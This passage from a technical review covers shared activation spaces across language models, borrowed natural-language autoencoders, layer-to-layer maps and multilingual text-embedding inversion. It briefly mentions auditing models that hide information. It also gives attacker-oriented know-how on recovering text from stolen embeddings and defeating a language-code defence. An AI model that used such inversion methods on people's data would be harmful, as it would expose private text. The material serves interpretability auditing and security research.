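The researchers built the space from Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM2-1.7B and Falcon3-3B, using hidden states from halfway through each model at 1.42 million matched positions. The training loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{self}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{cross}} + 0.1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{nce}}$$

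$\mathcal{L}_{\text{self}}$ penalises errors in mapping a hidden state into the shared space and back to its own model, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cross}}$ penalises errors in mapping it through the shared space to a different model. The contrastive loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{nce}}$ pulls together the shared vectors that two models give to the same text and pushes apart those of different texts.

### Adding a model afterwards

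Once the space is finished, the researchers freeze it and add new models by onboarding. They run the new model $u$ and the four original ones on the same matched prefixes, and average the original models' shared vectors to get a target $c(x)$ for each text. The new model's two matrices then train on

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{on}} = \mathcal{L}^u_{\text{self}} + \mathbb{E}_x\lVert E_u(h_u(x)) - c(x)\rVert^2$$

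Nothing else changes, so all existing tools in the space still work for the earlier models. When OLMo-2-7B was added this way using 10,000 matched positions, the closest of 3,600 candidate vectors belonged to the right text 99.6% of the time. Using 100,000 positions brought no real improvement. With 3,000 positions, the figure was 88% to 89%, but that run also used smaller batches.

The 10,000 positions are far fewer than the 469,000 texts in the first stage of the Universal Activation Verbalizer, but they are only used to fit two matrices to an existing space. The round trip through this space captured about 98% of the variation in the four original models' hidden states but only 73% in OLMo's. A likely reason is that OLMo's hidden states have 4,096 numbers, which must be reduced to 3,072.

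High accuracy on this matching test also depends on familiar text. On 3,600 texts from other collections, the closest vector was the right one only 61% to 79% of the time, depending on the pair of models. The right vector was among the ten closest 80% to 91% of the time, so most errors were confusions with similar texts.

### What the borrowed NLA describes

The researchers onboarded Qwen2.5-7B, which has a released NLA, and translated the other models' hidden states into its space without changing the NLA. To test the descriptions, they used texts from nine categories: refusal, mathematics, science, factual questions, sycophancy, toxicity, sentiment, emotion and bias. They trained a simple classifier to identify a text's category from the words in descriptions of Qwen2.5-7B's own hidden states, then ran it on descriptions of the translated ones. They also measured how closely the NLA's reconstructor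 could use each description to rebuild Qwen2.5-7B's hidden state for the same text.

| Hidden states from | Category accuracy | Reconstruction cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (native) | 95.3% | 0.866 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 94.4% | 0.824 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 91.1% | 0.827 |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.2% | 0.820 |
| Falcon3-3B | 88.2% | 0.820 |
| OLMo-2-7B (onboarded) | 84.9% | 0.848 |

Guessing would give 11.1% accuracy, and reconstructions had a cosine similarity of about 0.33 with hidden states from the wrong text. The translated descriptions clearly carry information about the input.

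However, the categories are easy to tell apart. Each one draws on its own collections, such as school mathematics problems or sentences from film reviews, so the classifier can succeed if a description conveys only the kind of text. The same type of classifier reached 79.6% when trained on the original texts, less than when trained on the descriptions, probably because the NLA uses a more uniform vocabulary.

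OLMo's lower average of 85% comes almost entirely from sentiment texts. The classifier recognised 6% of them, but at least 86% of the texts in each of the other categories. A separate classifier that worked directly in the shared space did not have this problem, so the information was probably lost during translation into Qwen2.5-7B's space or when the NLA described the result.

The NLA's descriptions of one medical text all identified it as medical writing about cancer, but they differed on what it reported. Given Qwen2.5-7B's own hidden state, the NLA described a health magazine article about cancer and the findings of a prevention trial. Given translated states, it described an article on aging and cancer for Llama, one on prostate-cancer imaging for SmolLM2, and one on a debate about cancer and diet for OLMo.

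These differences may not come only from translation, because an NLA can also produce false details about its own model. In one of Anthropic's examples, an NLA described a text as mentioning a white jacket when it did not. Anthropic's researchers look for recurring themes in the descriptions instead of relying on single claims, and try to confirm them by other means. An auditor using a borrowed NLA has even more reason to do the same, since a false detail could come from the NLA or from the translation.

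### Only compatible models took part

Before building the shared space, the researchers screened nine candidate models for compatibility. They fitted a linear map from each candidate's hidden states to those of Llama-3.2-3B, using 40,000 matched positions. They checked how often the Llama vector closest to a mapped state, out of 4,096, belonged to the right text, and kept only the candidates that scored above 50%.

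| Candidate | Right text ranked first | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 99.6% | Kept |
| Falcon3-3B | 99.3% | Kept |
| OLMo-2-7B | 98.9% | Kept |
| Qwen3-4B | 98.6% | Kept |
| Yi-1.5-6B | 4.7% | Rejected |
| Mistral-7B | 2.6% | Rejected |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 1.7% | Rejected |
| Gemma-3-4B | 1.0% | Rejected |
| Apertus-8B | 0.1% | Rejected |

No candidate scored near the threshold, so its exact value made no difference. Using Qwen instead of Llama as the reference also split the candidates the same way. More than half failed, so the high accuracy of the shared space and the borrowed NLA is evidence only about models that pass.

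The researchers later added ten more models with 1.2 to 14.8 billion parameters, and all of them matched almost perfectly. These were other sizes and versions from the Llama, Qwen, SmolLM and Falcon families, so the results show that a compatible family tends to stay compatible as its models get larger. They don't show that new families are likely to be compatible.

The cause of the sharp split is unknown, but a lack of shared information seems unlikely to explain all of it. A linear map from Llama to Apertus captured 30% of the variation in Apertus's hidden states, not much less than the 35% for OLMo, which passed. The map from Apertus to Llama did much worse than always predicting the average Llama state. A few extreme values in Apertus's hidden states could produce this pattern, because they would distort any prediction based on them.

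Families that fail this screen can still work with a different kind of adapter. With the same Qwen decoder, *Universal Activation Verbalizer* got similar scores for Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, and its best score was for a larger Yi model. Its adapter is nonlinear and trains on far more text. More importantly, the adapter only has to output soft tokens that help the decoder produce the right answer, and these don't need to match the hidden states the decoder would compute from the text. The screen therefore tests whether a linear map can align two models' hidden states closely enough to match individual texts, which is a stricter test than whether another model's decoder can learn to read them.

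### Describing features instead of hidden states

A sparse autoencoder breaks hidden states down into features. Each feature has its own direction in the model's space and often corresponds to a recognisable subject, such as weather or cooking. Interpretability researchers need a description of each feature, and a single layer can have tens of thousands of features. NLAs can describe these directions reasonably well, even though they are trained on full hidden states.

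In a small, informal experiment in 2026, an independent researcher used a regularised linear map to move 45 feature directions from Qwen2.5-7B into the space of Gemma-3-27B, then had Gemma's NLA describe them. The researcher fitted the map to the two models' average hidden states for about 800 sentences. On other sentences, the map's output had a cosine similarity of 0.87 to the correct Gemma vectors.

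The researcher then embedded all the descriptions and compared them by cosine similarity. On average, Gemma's description of a feature scored 0.16 higher with the Qwen NLA's description of the same feature than with the NLA's descriptions of the other features. Mixing each direction with an average Gemma hidden state raised the difference to 0.21, perhaps because the result looked more like the NLA's usual input.

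The descriptions generally kept the feature's subject, but one drifted from food and recipes to preparing mushrooms, and a reader without the original description would have had no reason to doubt it. The test also covered only one pair of models, and similarity between descriptions is a crude measure. Still, the result suggests that a linear map can carry a broad subject into a Gemma model, even though the smaller Gemma-3-4B failed the much stricter matching test.

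*SAEVerbalizer* (2026) uses a decoder trained to explain features, called a verbalizer, which is built on a model with 27 billion parameters. Separate adapters translate feature directions from models with 1 billion and 4 billion parameters for this verbalizer, and training them doesn't require any explained features from the smaller models. For the 1-billion-parameter model, the larger model's verbalizer did better on all three test sets than one built on the small model itself and trained on 24,000 explained features. As with the Qwen decoders of different sizes, the advantage of a larger model can outweigh the loss from translation.

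### A close match that the receiving model could not use

A decoder's description tests a translated hidden state only indirectly, because a capable decoder can write something sensible from a rough input. A more demanding test is to insert the translated state into another model and let that model continue its computation. Zhang and Xin (2026), in *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, tried this with two small Pythia models, which share a tokenizer. They used a linear map to translate hidden states from Pythia-160M and inserted them about two thirds of the way through Pythia-410M.

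The map looked excellent on paper. After rescaling to length 1, its output had a cosine similarity of about 0.97 to the larger model's own hidden states. Zhang and Xin then gave the larger model 396 questions that required combining several facts from a passage, and counted how often its output contained the right answer:

| What the larger model received | Right answer in output |
|---|---|
| Its normal hidden states | 8.8% |
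| Its own hidden states, reinserted | 8.8% |
| A small amount of the translated states, added | 9.3% |
| A blend with 30% translated states | 4.9% |
| Translated states only | 0.3% |
| Translated states only, scaled to the right length | 0.8% |
| Translated states from the wrong questions | 0.6% |
| Random vectors of the right length | 0.0% |

Adding a little of the translated states made no reliable difference, and replacing the original states with them destroyed the model's answers. Reinserting the model's own states changed nothing, so the insertion method did not cause this. The translated vectors were about 80 times too short, with an average length of 0.85 compared with 68.7, but correcting their length hardly helped.

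The failure to improve the answers is weak evidence against transfer. The larger model already had the whole passage and question, so a smaller model had little to add, and it answered only about 35 of the 396 questions correctly to begin with. The collapse after replacement is stronger evidence, because a good copy of the hidden states should at least have preserved those answers.

A similarity of 0.97 leaves more room for error than it appears to. If a map captures only part of a vector and misses the rest, the cosine similarity is the square root of the share of the squared length that it captures:

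$$\cos = \sqrt{0.94} \approx 0.97$$

A map can therefore miss 6% of the squared length and still reach 0.97. If most of a hidden state's length lies in a few directions that vary little with the text's meaning, the missing 6% could contain much of what the later layers need. Translated states from the wrong questions did about as badly as those from the right ones, which fits this explanation. But all the replacement results are too close to zero to show much about which information survived.

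### Why the results differ

The shared space passed a similar test. *One Adapter Pair per Model* replaced one hidden state halfway through a model with a translated one from another model and let the remaining layers predict the next token. The prediction matched the receiving model's normal one in 72% to 88% of cases, depending on the pair. The two unmodified models agreed with each other only 59% to 67% of the time, so the receiving model could use the translated state while mostly keeping its own behaviour. For example, when Llama's hidden state went into Qwen, the combined model introduced itself as Qwen.

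This intervention changed less than the one in the Pythia test. It altered only the state at the last position, so the later layers could still use the receiving model's own states for the earlier text to fill in anything missing from the translation. Zhang and Xin's replacement affected the states across the prompt, leaving no unaltered states to use in this way. The tasks also differed, and predicting the next word of ordinary text is usually easier than combining several facts.

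The maps also had different training goals. Zhang and Xin fitted theirs to hidden states rescaled to length 1, which leaves the strongest directions dominant. The shared space uses whitening, which gives errors in weaker directions more weight during training. Whitening might have helped the Pythia map, but confirming this would require a test on the same two models.

The choice of models explains another apparent contradiction. In a second informal experiment from 2026, an independent researcher compared six models with about 1 to 3 billion parameters and found only weak similarity between model families. The researcher used centred kernel alignment, which compares how two models arrange the same texts and ranges from about 0 for unrelated arrangements to 1 for identical ones. The best pair of layers scored about 0.2 between families, compared with 0.91 between two sizes of Llama.

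The same researcher trained classifiers on one model and used a linear map to apply them to another. A classifier that recognised sports news was 97% accurate when transferred between the two Llama models. The best accuracy between Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-1.5B was 71% for sports news and 64% for toxicity, while accuracy for sentiment was close to the 50% expected from guessing. By contrast, a shared classifier in the Universal Activation Bus separated toxic texts from others almost perfectly for every model.

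Every comparison between families in that informal experiment included a Gemma or Pythia model, so none paired Llama with Qwen, which matched 98.6% of the time in the compatibility screen. Gemma-3-4B failed that screen, and no Pythia model was a candidate. Poor transfer to Gemma or Pythia and good transfer between Llama and Qwen can therefore both be real. Model size alone doesn't explain the difference, since SmolLM2 matched best with only 1.7 billion parameters.

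Some tasks also require more precision than others. A verbalizer can get the topic right from a slightly wrong vector, especially if its adapter was trained on the target's hidden states and the correct texts. Another model's later layers have not been trained on translated states, and small errors may disrupt their output. Even a verbalizer tends to get details wrong before it gets the topic wrong. A foreign decoder lost accuracy mainly on facts, and the borrowed NLA kept the subject of cancer but changed the study.

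An auditor can start with the compatibility screen, because it only requires running two models on the same texts and solving for one matrix. If the target model passes, adding it to an existing space takes little more work. If it fails, as Gemma-3-4B did, a trained soft-token adapter has better evidence behind it, but that approach needs hundreds of thousands of texts and a separate adapter for each layer.

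## Moving an inverter from one layer to another

An auditor who can read one layer of a model still has dozens of others to examine. Connecting two layers of the same model is easier than connecting two models, because the layers share a tokenizer, so their token positions match, and in most models their hidden states have the same length. Their axes also largely agree because of how a language model builds up its hidden states.

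Most current language models have a residual design, in which each layer computes an update and adds it to a running vector. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write this as

$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell(h_\ell)$$

Here $F_\ell$ is the update, which also depends on the hidden states at earlier token positions. If a direction represents weather in one layer, it usually still does in the next, because the update changes only part of the vector. The hidden states of two separately trained models are not related by an update like this.

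Belrose and colleagues compared how the numbers in a hidden state vary together at each layer of Pythia 12B, and found that the patterns gradually became less alike as the layers got further apart. This drift looked smooth only after they removed two dimensions that have extreme values from about layer 4 onwards. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) describes the drift as a slow rotation from axes that suit the input tokens towards axes that suit predicting the next token.

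### The map between two layers

Adding up the updates between layer $k$ and a later layer $l$ gives

$$h_l = h_k + \sum_{j=k}^{l-1} F_j(h_j)$$

An affine map, which is a matrix plus a constant vector, can approximate this. The least-squares solution is

$$\hat h_l = A h_k + b, \qquad A = C_{lk}C_{kk}^{-1}, \qquad b = \mu_l - A\mu_k$$

The vectors $\mu_k$ and $\mu_l$ are the two layers' average hidden states, $C_{kk}$ is the covariance matrix of layer $k$, and $C_{lk}$ is the covariance between the two layers. To invert a hidden state $h_k$ from layer $k$ using an inverter trained on layer $l$, the auditor gives the inverter $Ah_k + b$.

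This map can account for $h_k$ itself and for any part of the updates that is a linear function of $h_k$. It misses the rest, because the updates involve nonlinear calculations and bring in information from earlier tokens that $h_k$ may not contain. Every layer in between adds another part that the map can't predict, so the error should grow with distance. If each of these parts has a variance of 0.05 and they are uncorrelated, the error variance is 0.05 at the next layer and 0.5 ten layers later.

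*Jump to Conclusions* (2023) fitted a linear map for every pair of layers and found that the maps worked better than using the hidden states unchanged. The improvement was especially large on BERT, where unchanged hidden states were a poor match between most layers. BERT rescales its hidden state after every addition to it, which may be part of the reason. *Normalized Narrow Jump To Conclusions* (2024) found that linear maps in GPT2-XL, Phi3-Mini and Llama2-7B became less accurate as the jump got longer. *Activation Transport Operators* (2025) used linear maps to predict individual features at layer 10. Maps from one or four layers earlier captured more than 95% of the variation in many features, but maps over longer jumps did worse.

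The last two studies both found exceptions too. Jumps to the final few layers were often more accurate than a single step between early layers, and some very long jumps into deep layers did better than shorter ones. These scores divide the error by the total variation at the destination, so they can rise with distance if the later layer varies more in directions that are easy to predict. A high score therefore doesn't guarantee that the map keeps the details an inverter needs.

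### A separate module for each layer

The tuned lens is an early example of a shared output stage with a small module for each layer. It doesn't recover the input text. It shows which next token a model would predict if it stopped at a given layer. An older method, the logit lens, applies the model's final step directly to an earlier hidden state. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, it gave no sensible predictions before layer 21. Belrose and colleagues added an affine map, called a translator, for each layer:

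$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell) = \mathrm{LayerNorm}[A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell]\,W_U$$

LayerNorm rescales the vector, and $W_U$ converts it into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Both come from the model and stay fixed. Only the translator is trained, with the model's final prediction as its target.

Belrose and colleagues also ran each translator on layers it wasn't trained for. They measured the transfer penalty, the average increase in cross-entropy loss compared with the translator's own layer. In Pythia 12B the penalties were generally low, especially between neighbouring layers. They were larger between layers whose hidden states varied in less similar ways (the rank correlation between similarity and penalty was −0.78). A translator trained on a layer with the two extreme dimensions did worse on a layer without them than the other way round. An inverter could have the same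 problem if it relied on a few unusually large numbers.

The translators trained on LLaMA 13B also worked on Vicuna 13B, a version fine-tuned for chat. Belrose and colleagues found that the transferred translators' predictions were at worst 0.3 bits per byte further from Vicuna's final output than those of a lens trained on Vicuna itself. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness conversations, the two lenses did not differ significantly.

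Translators can connect any two layers by way of the last one. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) used them to bring all layers into similar axes before passing them to one shared sparse autoencoder, then inverted them to return to the original layer. With translators of the form $h + W_\ell h + b_\ell$, combining one layer's translator with another's inverse gives

$$\hat h_l = (I + W_l)^{-1}\big[(I + W_k)h_k + b_k - b_l\big]$$

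A model with 32 layers needs 32 translators, one per layer, instead of 992 separate maps, one for each ordered pair of layers. However, the translators are trained only to predict the next token, so they may distort information about the earlier text. A map fitted directly between the two layers is probably safer for inversion.

*Universal Activation Verbalizer* trains a separate soft-token adapter for each layer. The researchers tried six layers of Qwen3-4B, from layer 3 to layer 33, and trained the verbalizer afresh for each one. Scores generally rose from the early to the middle layers, and layer 27 had the best token F1, though the differences were small. These scores are a useful baseline for transfer, because a verbalizer moved to layer 3 should do slightly worse even if the move itself loses nothing.

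The researchers list the cost of these adapters as a limitation. At 14.3 GPU-hours per pass for a 12B target, covering 40 layers would take 572 GPU-hours. A fitted map might avoid most of this. The adapter's first step is linear, with some matrix $M$ and constant $c$, so it can absorb the map between layers:

$$M(Ah_k + b) + c = (MA)h_k + (Mb + c)$$

This gives an adapter for layer $k$ with the same structure as the old one, without further training. The researchers didn't test this shortcut.

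### One decoder that knows the layer number

A single decoder can also learn to read several layers. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models to answer questions about hidden states from 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through a target model. The prompt gives the layer number, a row of placeholder tokens and a question. At each placeholder, the method adds a hidden state $v_i$ to the oracle's own hidden state $h_i$ near the start of its computation:

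$$h_i' = h_i + \lVert h_i\rVert\,\frac{v_i}{\lVert v_i\rVert}$$

This gives every added vector the same length as the oracle's own vector, so differences in scale between layers don't matter. The oracle still has to learn how the layers' directions differ.

The training data contained about a million examples. In about 600,000 of them, the oracle had to predict the tokens before or after the ones whose hidden states it received, a task close to inversion. The rest were yes-or-no questions about texts and questions about a model's instructions. For Qwen3-8B, training on all three depths took about 10 GPU-hours.

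Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on layers that were not in the training data, using yes-or-no classification questions. Accuracy at 33% and 66% depth was about as good as at the trained depths, but much worse at 0% and 10%. They suggest that the earliest layers contain less of the relevant information and are also unlike anything the oracle trained on. The test can't separate these explanations, but an oracle trained on the 10% layer would show how much of the drop comes from transfer.

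The successful layers also lay between trained ones, while the unsuccessful ones lay outside the trained range. The result therefore supports training a decoder on a few spread-out layers and using it on the layers between them, but not far beyond them. Yes-or-no questions are also an easy test. Foreign decoders tend to lose specific facts before they lose the general subject, and the same might happen on an unseen layer.

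Some layers can be less useful than others even when an inverter has trained on all of them. On three tests that involved finding information a model was hiding, the oracles did worse with hidden states from 75% depth than from 50%, although they had trained on both. An auditor should therefore try several layers before concluding that a model isn't hiding anything.

It is unclear how much including the layer number in the prompt helps, because Karvonen and colleagues didn't compare their oracles with versions that received no layer number or the wrong one. An oracle may be able to recognise the layer from the hidden state. For an unseen layer, the prompt also contains a number that never appeared in that position during training.

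### Running a single-layer NLA on other layers

NLAs would benefit most from transfer between layers, because each training run takes a lot of compute and covers only one layer. Runs still covered a single layer in November 2026, when *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) trained all its NLAs on layer 24 of Qwen3-8B. Blasi Núñez and colleagues didn't test reuse on other layers either.

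The most direct evidence is an informal experiment that an independent researcher posted on a forum in 2026. The researcher trained an NLA on layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B, then ran it unchanged on all 28 layers, using 2,000 texts from sources such as Wikipedia, PubMed and Reddit.

At layers 10 through 25, the vectors rebuilt from the NLA's descriptions had a cosine similarity above 0.50 to the real hidden states. The correct hidden state was among the ten closest of 500 more than 40% of the time, compared with 2% by chance. All scores were highest at layer 20. At layers 0, 1 and 27, the NLA's descriptions were no better than descriptions of unrelated texts. Rescaling the hidden states to the typical length at layer 20 made almost no difference, so the lower scores at other layers came from the hidden states' directions.

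The researcher also measured cross-layer consistency, the similarity between the vectors rebuilt from different layers for the same text. Vectors from neighbouring middle layers were moderately similar, while those from layer 27 resembled none of the others. Consistency alone can't show that a description is right, since an NLA could make the same mistake at two layers.

The researcher concluded that a few NLAs spread across a model could cover all its layers with little loss of accuracy, which is too optimistic for layers far from 20. The fraction of variance explained stayed above zero from layer 10 to layer 25, but always predicting the average hidden state would score zero. As with fine-tuned copies, these scores may understate the quality of the descriptions, because the reconstructor learned to produce only layer-20 vectors. Nobody graded the descriptions themselves, and the experiment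 covered one NLA for one model. The researcher also didn't try fitting a map to layer 20 first, which might have recovered part of the loss.

### Inverters at different depths

None of these tests measures how much of the original text an inverter recovers from a layer it wasn't trained on. *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* doesn't either, because its inverters read only the middle layer, even in the transfer test between Llama models.

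The same study does show how depth affects its search for a matching input, which uses the model's weights and needs no new training for another layer. The researchers used 479 prompts of up to 63 tokens on Llama 2 7B Chat. One version of the attack adjusts the input vectors freely, and the other builds them from a fixed set of directions:

| Hidden states taken after | Version | Token F1 | Prompts recovered exactly |
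|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 2 | Free | 88.2 | 52.6% |
| Layer 8 | Free | 87.9 | 6.1% |
| Layer 8 | Fixed directions | 82.6 | 48.2% |
| Layer 16 | Fixed directions | 69.1 | 31.7% |
| Layer 24 | Fixed directions | 75.3 | 27.4% |
| Layer 32 | Fixed directions | 56.0 | 4.0% |

Exact recovery became rarer with depth. The difficulty of the search probably explains much of this decline, which doesn't prove that the text had disappeared from the hidden states. Token F1 was higher at layer 24 than at layer 16, where the search stalled earlier and inserted words from other languages. The SIPIT program also recovered every test prompt from GPT-2's last layer.

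To test transfer directly, researchers could train one inverter on a middle layer and run it on all the others, with and without a fitted map. They would also need to train a separate inverter on each layer, to distinguish the loss in performance caused by transfer from the effect of depth.

### Who can fit the maps

An auditor with the weights could run this test easily. Running the model once on a text gives the hidden states at every layer, so each token position provides a matching pair of vectors for any two layers. If hidden states have 4,096 numbers, fitting an unregularised affine map takes at least 4,097 positions, or roughly 3,000 words of English. A reliable map needs more, but text is easy to get, and the auditor can check the map on new passages.

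An outsider usually sees only the layer that leaks. Even if they can query the target for that layer's hidden states, as *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* assumes, they can't fit a map to a layer they have never seen. But an outsider who already has an inverter for another layer could fit a map if they had kept that layer's hidden states for known texts and could run the same texts through the target again.

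Some outsiders have the model's full weights. In one system that splits a model between several servers, each server needs them because the system can change which layers that server runs. The operator of such a server can fit maps between layers as freely as an auditor can. Someone with only stolen hidden states and an inverter for a different layer has to use the inverter unchanged, and the available evidence suggests that this works best when the two layers are close together.

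## Inverting text in other languages

Most of the inverters described so far trained on English text, while many commercial encoders accept dozens of languages. This raises three separate questions:

- whether someone can invert a multilingual encoder's embeddings of French by training an inverter on French;
- whether an inverter trained on English also works on French embeddings from the same encoder;
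- whether one inverter can serve many languages.

An inverter often works well on the language it was trained on, and one inverter can cover several languages with a moderate loss in quality. An inverter used on a language it wasn't trained on usually recovers little more than the text's topic.

### Four languages and one encoder

Chen, Lent and Bjerva (2024), in *Text Embedding Inversion Security for Multilingual Language Models*, applied vec2text, with its cycle of drafts and corrections, to multilingual-e5-base (ME5), an open encoder. They trained separate inverters on English, French, German and Spanish, using 3 to 5 million sentences of news and everyday text for each. A fifth inverter trained on all four languages, with 1.25 million sentences from each. The main tests used texts of 32 tokens, and a further set allowed up to 64. These are the exact-match rates on 500 texts per language:

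| Language | Own inverter, 32 tokens | Four-language inverter, 32 tokens | Own inverter, up to 64 tokens | Average length with the 64-token limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 12.0% | 7.4% | 16.6% | 38 tokens |
| German | 47.4% | 29.6% | 30.8% | 50 tokens |
| French | 54.4% | 49.6% | 41.8% | 52 tokens |
| Spanish | 65.0% | 56.8% | 32.8% | 63 tokens |

The four-language inverter scored about five points lower than the separate inverters on English and French, eight lower on Spanish and 18 lower on German. It was trained on far less text in each language, so the smaller amount of data, rather than the mixing of languages, may explain some of the loss. An attacker who doesn't know the language of the stolen texts could reasonably accept this loss, since one inverter replaces four and training is expensive. The whole study took about 25,000 GPU-hours.

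English came last, which surprised Chen, Lent and Bjerva. One reason may be text length, shown in the last column of the table. Their collection contains the same texts in all four languages, but the Spanish versions are much longer in tokens. A 32-token limit probably cuts off about half of a typical Spanish sentence and much less of an English one, which leaves the Spanish inverter with less to recover. The exact-match rates at 32 tokens follow the same order as the lengths. But length can't explain everything, because English still came last with the 64-token limit, when its texts were the shortest.

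Translation may also play a part, because translated text can be more regular. The English texts are originals, while the others are machine translations that people checked. Chen, Lent and Bjerva tested this explanation by translating English texts into Spanish and back. They rejected it because the BLEU score was 17 on the translated texts and at least 32 on the originals. However, the inverter had trained on original English, so the translated English differed from its training data. For the other three languages, the training and test texts were both translations. A fairer test would also train an inverter on translated English.

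### Whether multilingual encoders are more exposed

Chen, Lent and Bjerva trained inverters for the multilingual encoder ME5 and the English encoder GTR-base on the same English passages from Natural Questions. The GTR inverter recovered 82% of texts exactly and the ME5 inverter 35%. They point out that GTR and the decoder are both built on T5, which may have helped. This is their most direct comparison, and it gives no evidence that covering more languages makes an encoder easier to invert. They nevertheless conclude that multilingual models may be more vulnerable than monolingual ones, partly because defences designed for English protect them less.

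Their evidence about noise is stronger. They added the same amount of random noise to both encoders' embeddings and ran the inverters with ten rounds of correction on texts from an English search benchmark:

| Encoder | Search quality, clean | Search quality, noisy | BLEU, clean | BLEU, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTR-base | 0.333 | 0.328 | 61.6 | 9.9 |
| ME5 | 0.351 | 0.329 | 49.1 | 34.1 |

The noise prevented most of the text recovery from GTR embeddings and barely affected search. With ME5, it harmed search more, and the inverter kept about 70% of its BLEU score. A company relying on this defence would therefore be worse off with ME5, although ME5 leaked less than GTR when no noise was added.

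*Against All Odds* (Chen, Biswas and colleagues, 2024), a later study by some of the same researchers, compared ME5 with monolingual encoders on other languages. After 50 rounds of correction, BLEU on Hebrew texts was 18.8 for ME5 and 10.6 for a Hebrew encoder. On Chinese texts, it was 17.5 for ME5 and 6.0 for a Chinese encoder. On German texts, the scores were 31.4 and 15.5, but the supposedly monolingual encoder was GTR, an English model. ME5 was therefore more exposed to inversion than two encoders built for one language and less exposed than a third. Because the comparison used only one monolingual encoder per language, these differences may depend more on how developers trained each encoder than on how many languages it covers.

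The encoder matters in other ways. Chen, Lent and Bjerva trained inverters for another multilingual encoder, a version of Sentence-BERT, on Finnish and Hungarian. BLEU reached only about 8 in each language, and the Finnish corrector mostly produced no text.

They also proposed a defence, which replaces the first number in each embedding with a code $c$ for the language of the text:

$$\tilde e = (c,\ e_2,\ e_3,\ \dots,\ e_n)$$

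Search quality stayed the same, presumably because every document in one language gets the same code. BLEU fell from 61.6 to 4.7 for GTR and from 49.1 to 10.5 for ME5. This drop probably shows how fragile an inverter is, because the other numbers still contain almost all the information. The tests used inverters trained on unmodified embeddings. An attacker who noticed the codes could train on embeddings with the same change, or put a typical value back in the first position. If the original embeddings had length 1, the attacker could even calculate the size of the missing number, though not its sign:

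$$|e_1| = \sqrt{1 - (e_2^2 + e_3^2 + \dots + e_n^2)}$$

### Twenty languages and twelve scripts

Chen, Biswas and colleagues extended the tests to 20 languages from eight families, written in 12 scripts. They trained inverters for ME5 on 12 of the languages, with 600,000 texts each for Hindi, Gujarati, Punjabi and Urdu and a million each for the others. They used the remaining eight, including Amharic, Korean and Yiddish, only for testing. The decoder was mT5, a model trained on about a hundred languages. The study took about 40,000 GPU-hours.

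With one inverter per language, BLEU was highest for Kazakh (44.5) and Mongolian (43.6), both written in Cyrillic. German and Punjabi reached about 31, Urdu 25.0, Arabic 22.9, Hebrew 18.8, Chinese 17.5 and Japanese 9.3.

The low scores for Chinese and Japanese may result from how words were counted, so they don't show that these languages are safer. According to the published counts, a 32-token text contained 17 words in German, six in Chinese and three in Japanese. Three words is implausibly few, so the scoring may have treated whole Japanese phrases as single words, in which case one wrong character would make the whole phrase count as wrong. The order reverses on ROUGE, where Chinese scores 83 and German 65. But some common ROUGE programs discard characters outside the Latin alphabet, which makes the score unreliable for most of these languages.

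To find out what helps an inverter, Chen, Biswas and colleagues also trained on pairs of languages. Some pairs shared a script, some shared a language family, and some shared neither. The table gives BLEU after 50 rounds of correction, with a range where they tried several partners:

| Language | Alone | Partner with the same script | Partner from the same family | Partner with neither in common |
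|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urdu | 25.0 | 50.1 | 31.4 to 33.0 | 31.8 |
| Kazakh | 44.5 | 52.4 | 49.9 | 34.5 to 38.2 |
| Turkish | 24.5 | 33.3 | 33.6 | 23.5 to 25.6 |
| Gujarati | 22.4 | not tested | 24.2 to 30.3 | 28.2 to 29.8 |
| Hindi | 22.3 | not tested | 27.9 to 28.9 | 24.0 to 28.6 |

The table leaves out the Kazakh and Urdu pair because its corrector failed and produced nonsense. The corrector trained on Punjabi alone failed in the same way, lowering BLEU from 31 for the first draft to zero. Punjabi's BLEU reached 53 when the inverter was also trained on Gujarati, but the failed Punjabi-only run makes adding Gujarati look more helpful than it was.

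Chen, Biswas and colleagues conclude that a shared script and family are necessary for the improvement, and that the amount of training text is not decisive, but their results only partly support this. Gujarati gained as much from Kazakh, an unrelated language in a different script (BLEU 29.8), as from Hindi (29.5). Urdu also scored about the same with Turkish as with related languages. The partner language contributed 600,000 texts in all of these pairs, so the extra text may have helped more than the relationship between the languages.

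Related partners appear to be much better for Kazakh and Turkish. But the researchers limited the unrelated pairs to 600,000 texts per language, so Kazakh and Turkish had 40% less text in those pairs than in the other columns, which alone could have lowered their scores.

The best evidence that a shared script helps comes from Urdu, whose score doubled when the inverter also trained on Arabic. Arabic contributed a million texts, more than any other language paired with Urdu in the table, but that difference can't easily explain a gain of 25 points. The two languages share most of their letters, and Urdu has many Arabic loanwords. An attacker with little text in one language could therefore also train on a language that has the same script and more available text.

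### The right content in the wrong language

All of these inverters were trained on the language they had to recover. When an inverter is used on a language it wasn't trained on, it often recovers the content but outputs it in the wrong language, which researchers call language confusion. In one test by Chen, Biswas and colleagues, an inverter trained on German turned the embedding of an Arabic text into a mostly coherent German sentence with an English word in it.

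This is likely because multilingual encoders have to give a text and its translation similar embeddings, so that a search in one language can find documents in another. ME5 does this much better than GTR, scoring 0.288 to GTR's 0.145 in Chen, Lent and Bjerva's tests of search across languages. The ME5 embedding of a French sentence is therefore close to the embedding of its English translation, and an inverter trained on English writes something like that translation.

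GTR's inverter also trained on English, but it mostly wrote in the language of the original text when Chen, Lent and Bjerva tested it on French, German and Spanish. GTR's training did less to encourage similar embeddings for translations, so its embeddings may keep more of the spelling of individual words. But when Chen, Biswas and colleagues gave Chinese texts to a GTR inverter trained on German, it produced a mixture of German, English and other languages, while its ME5 counterpart mostly wrote in German.

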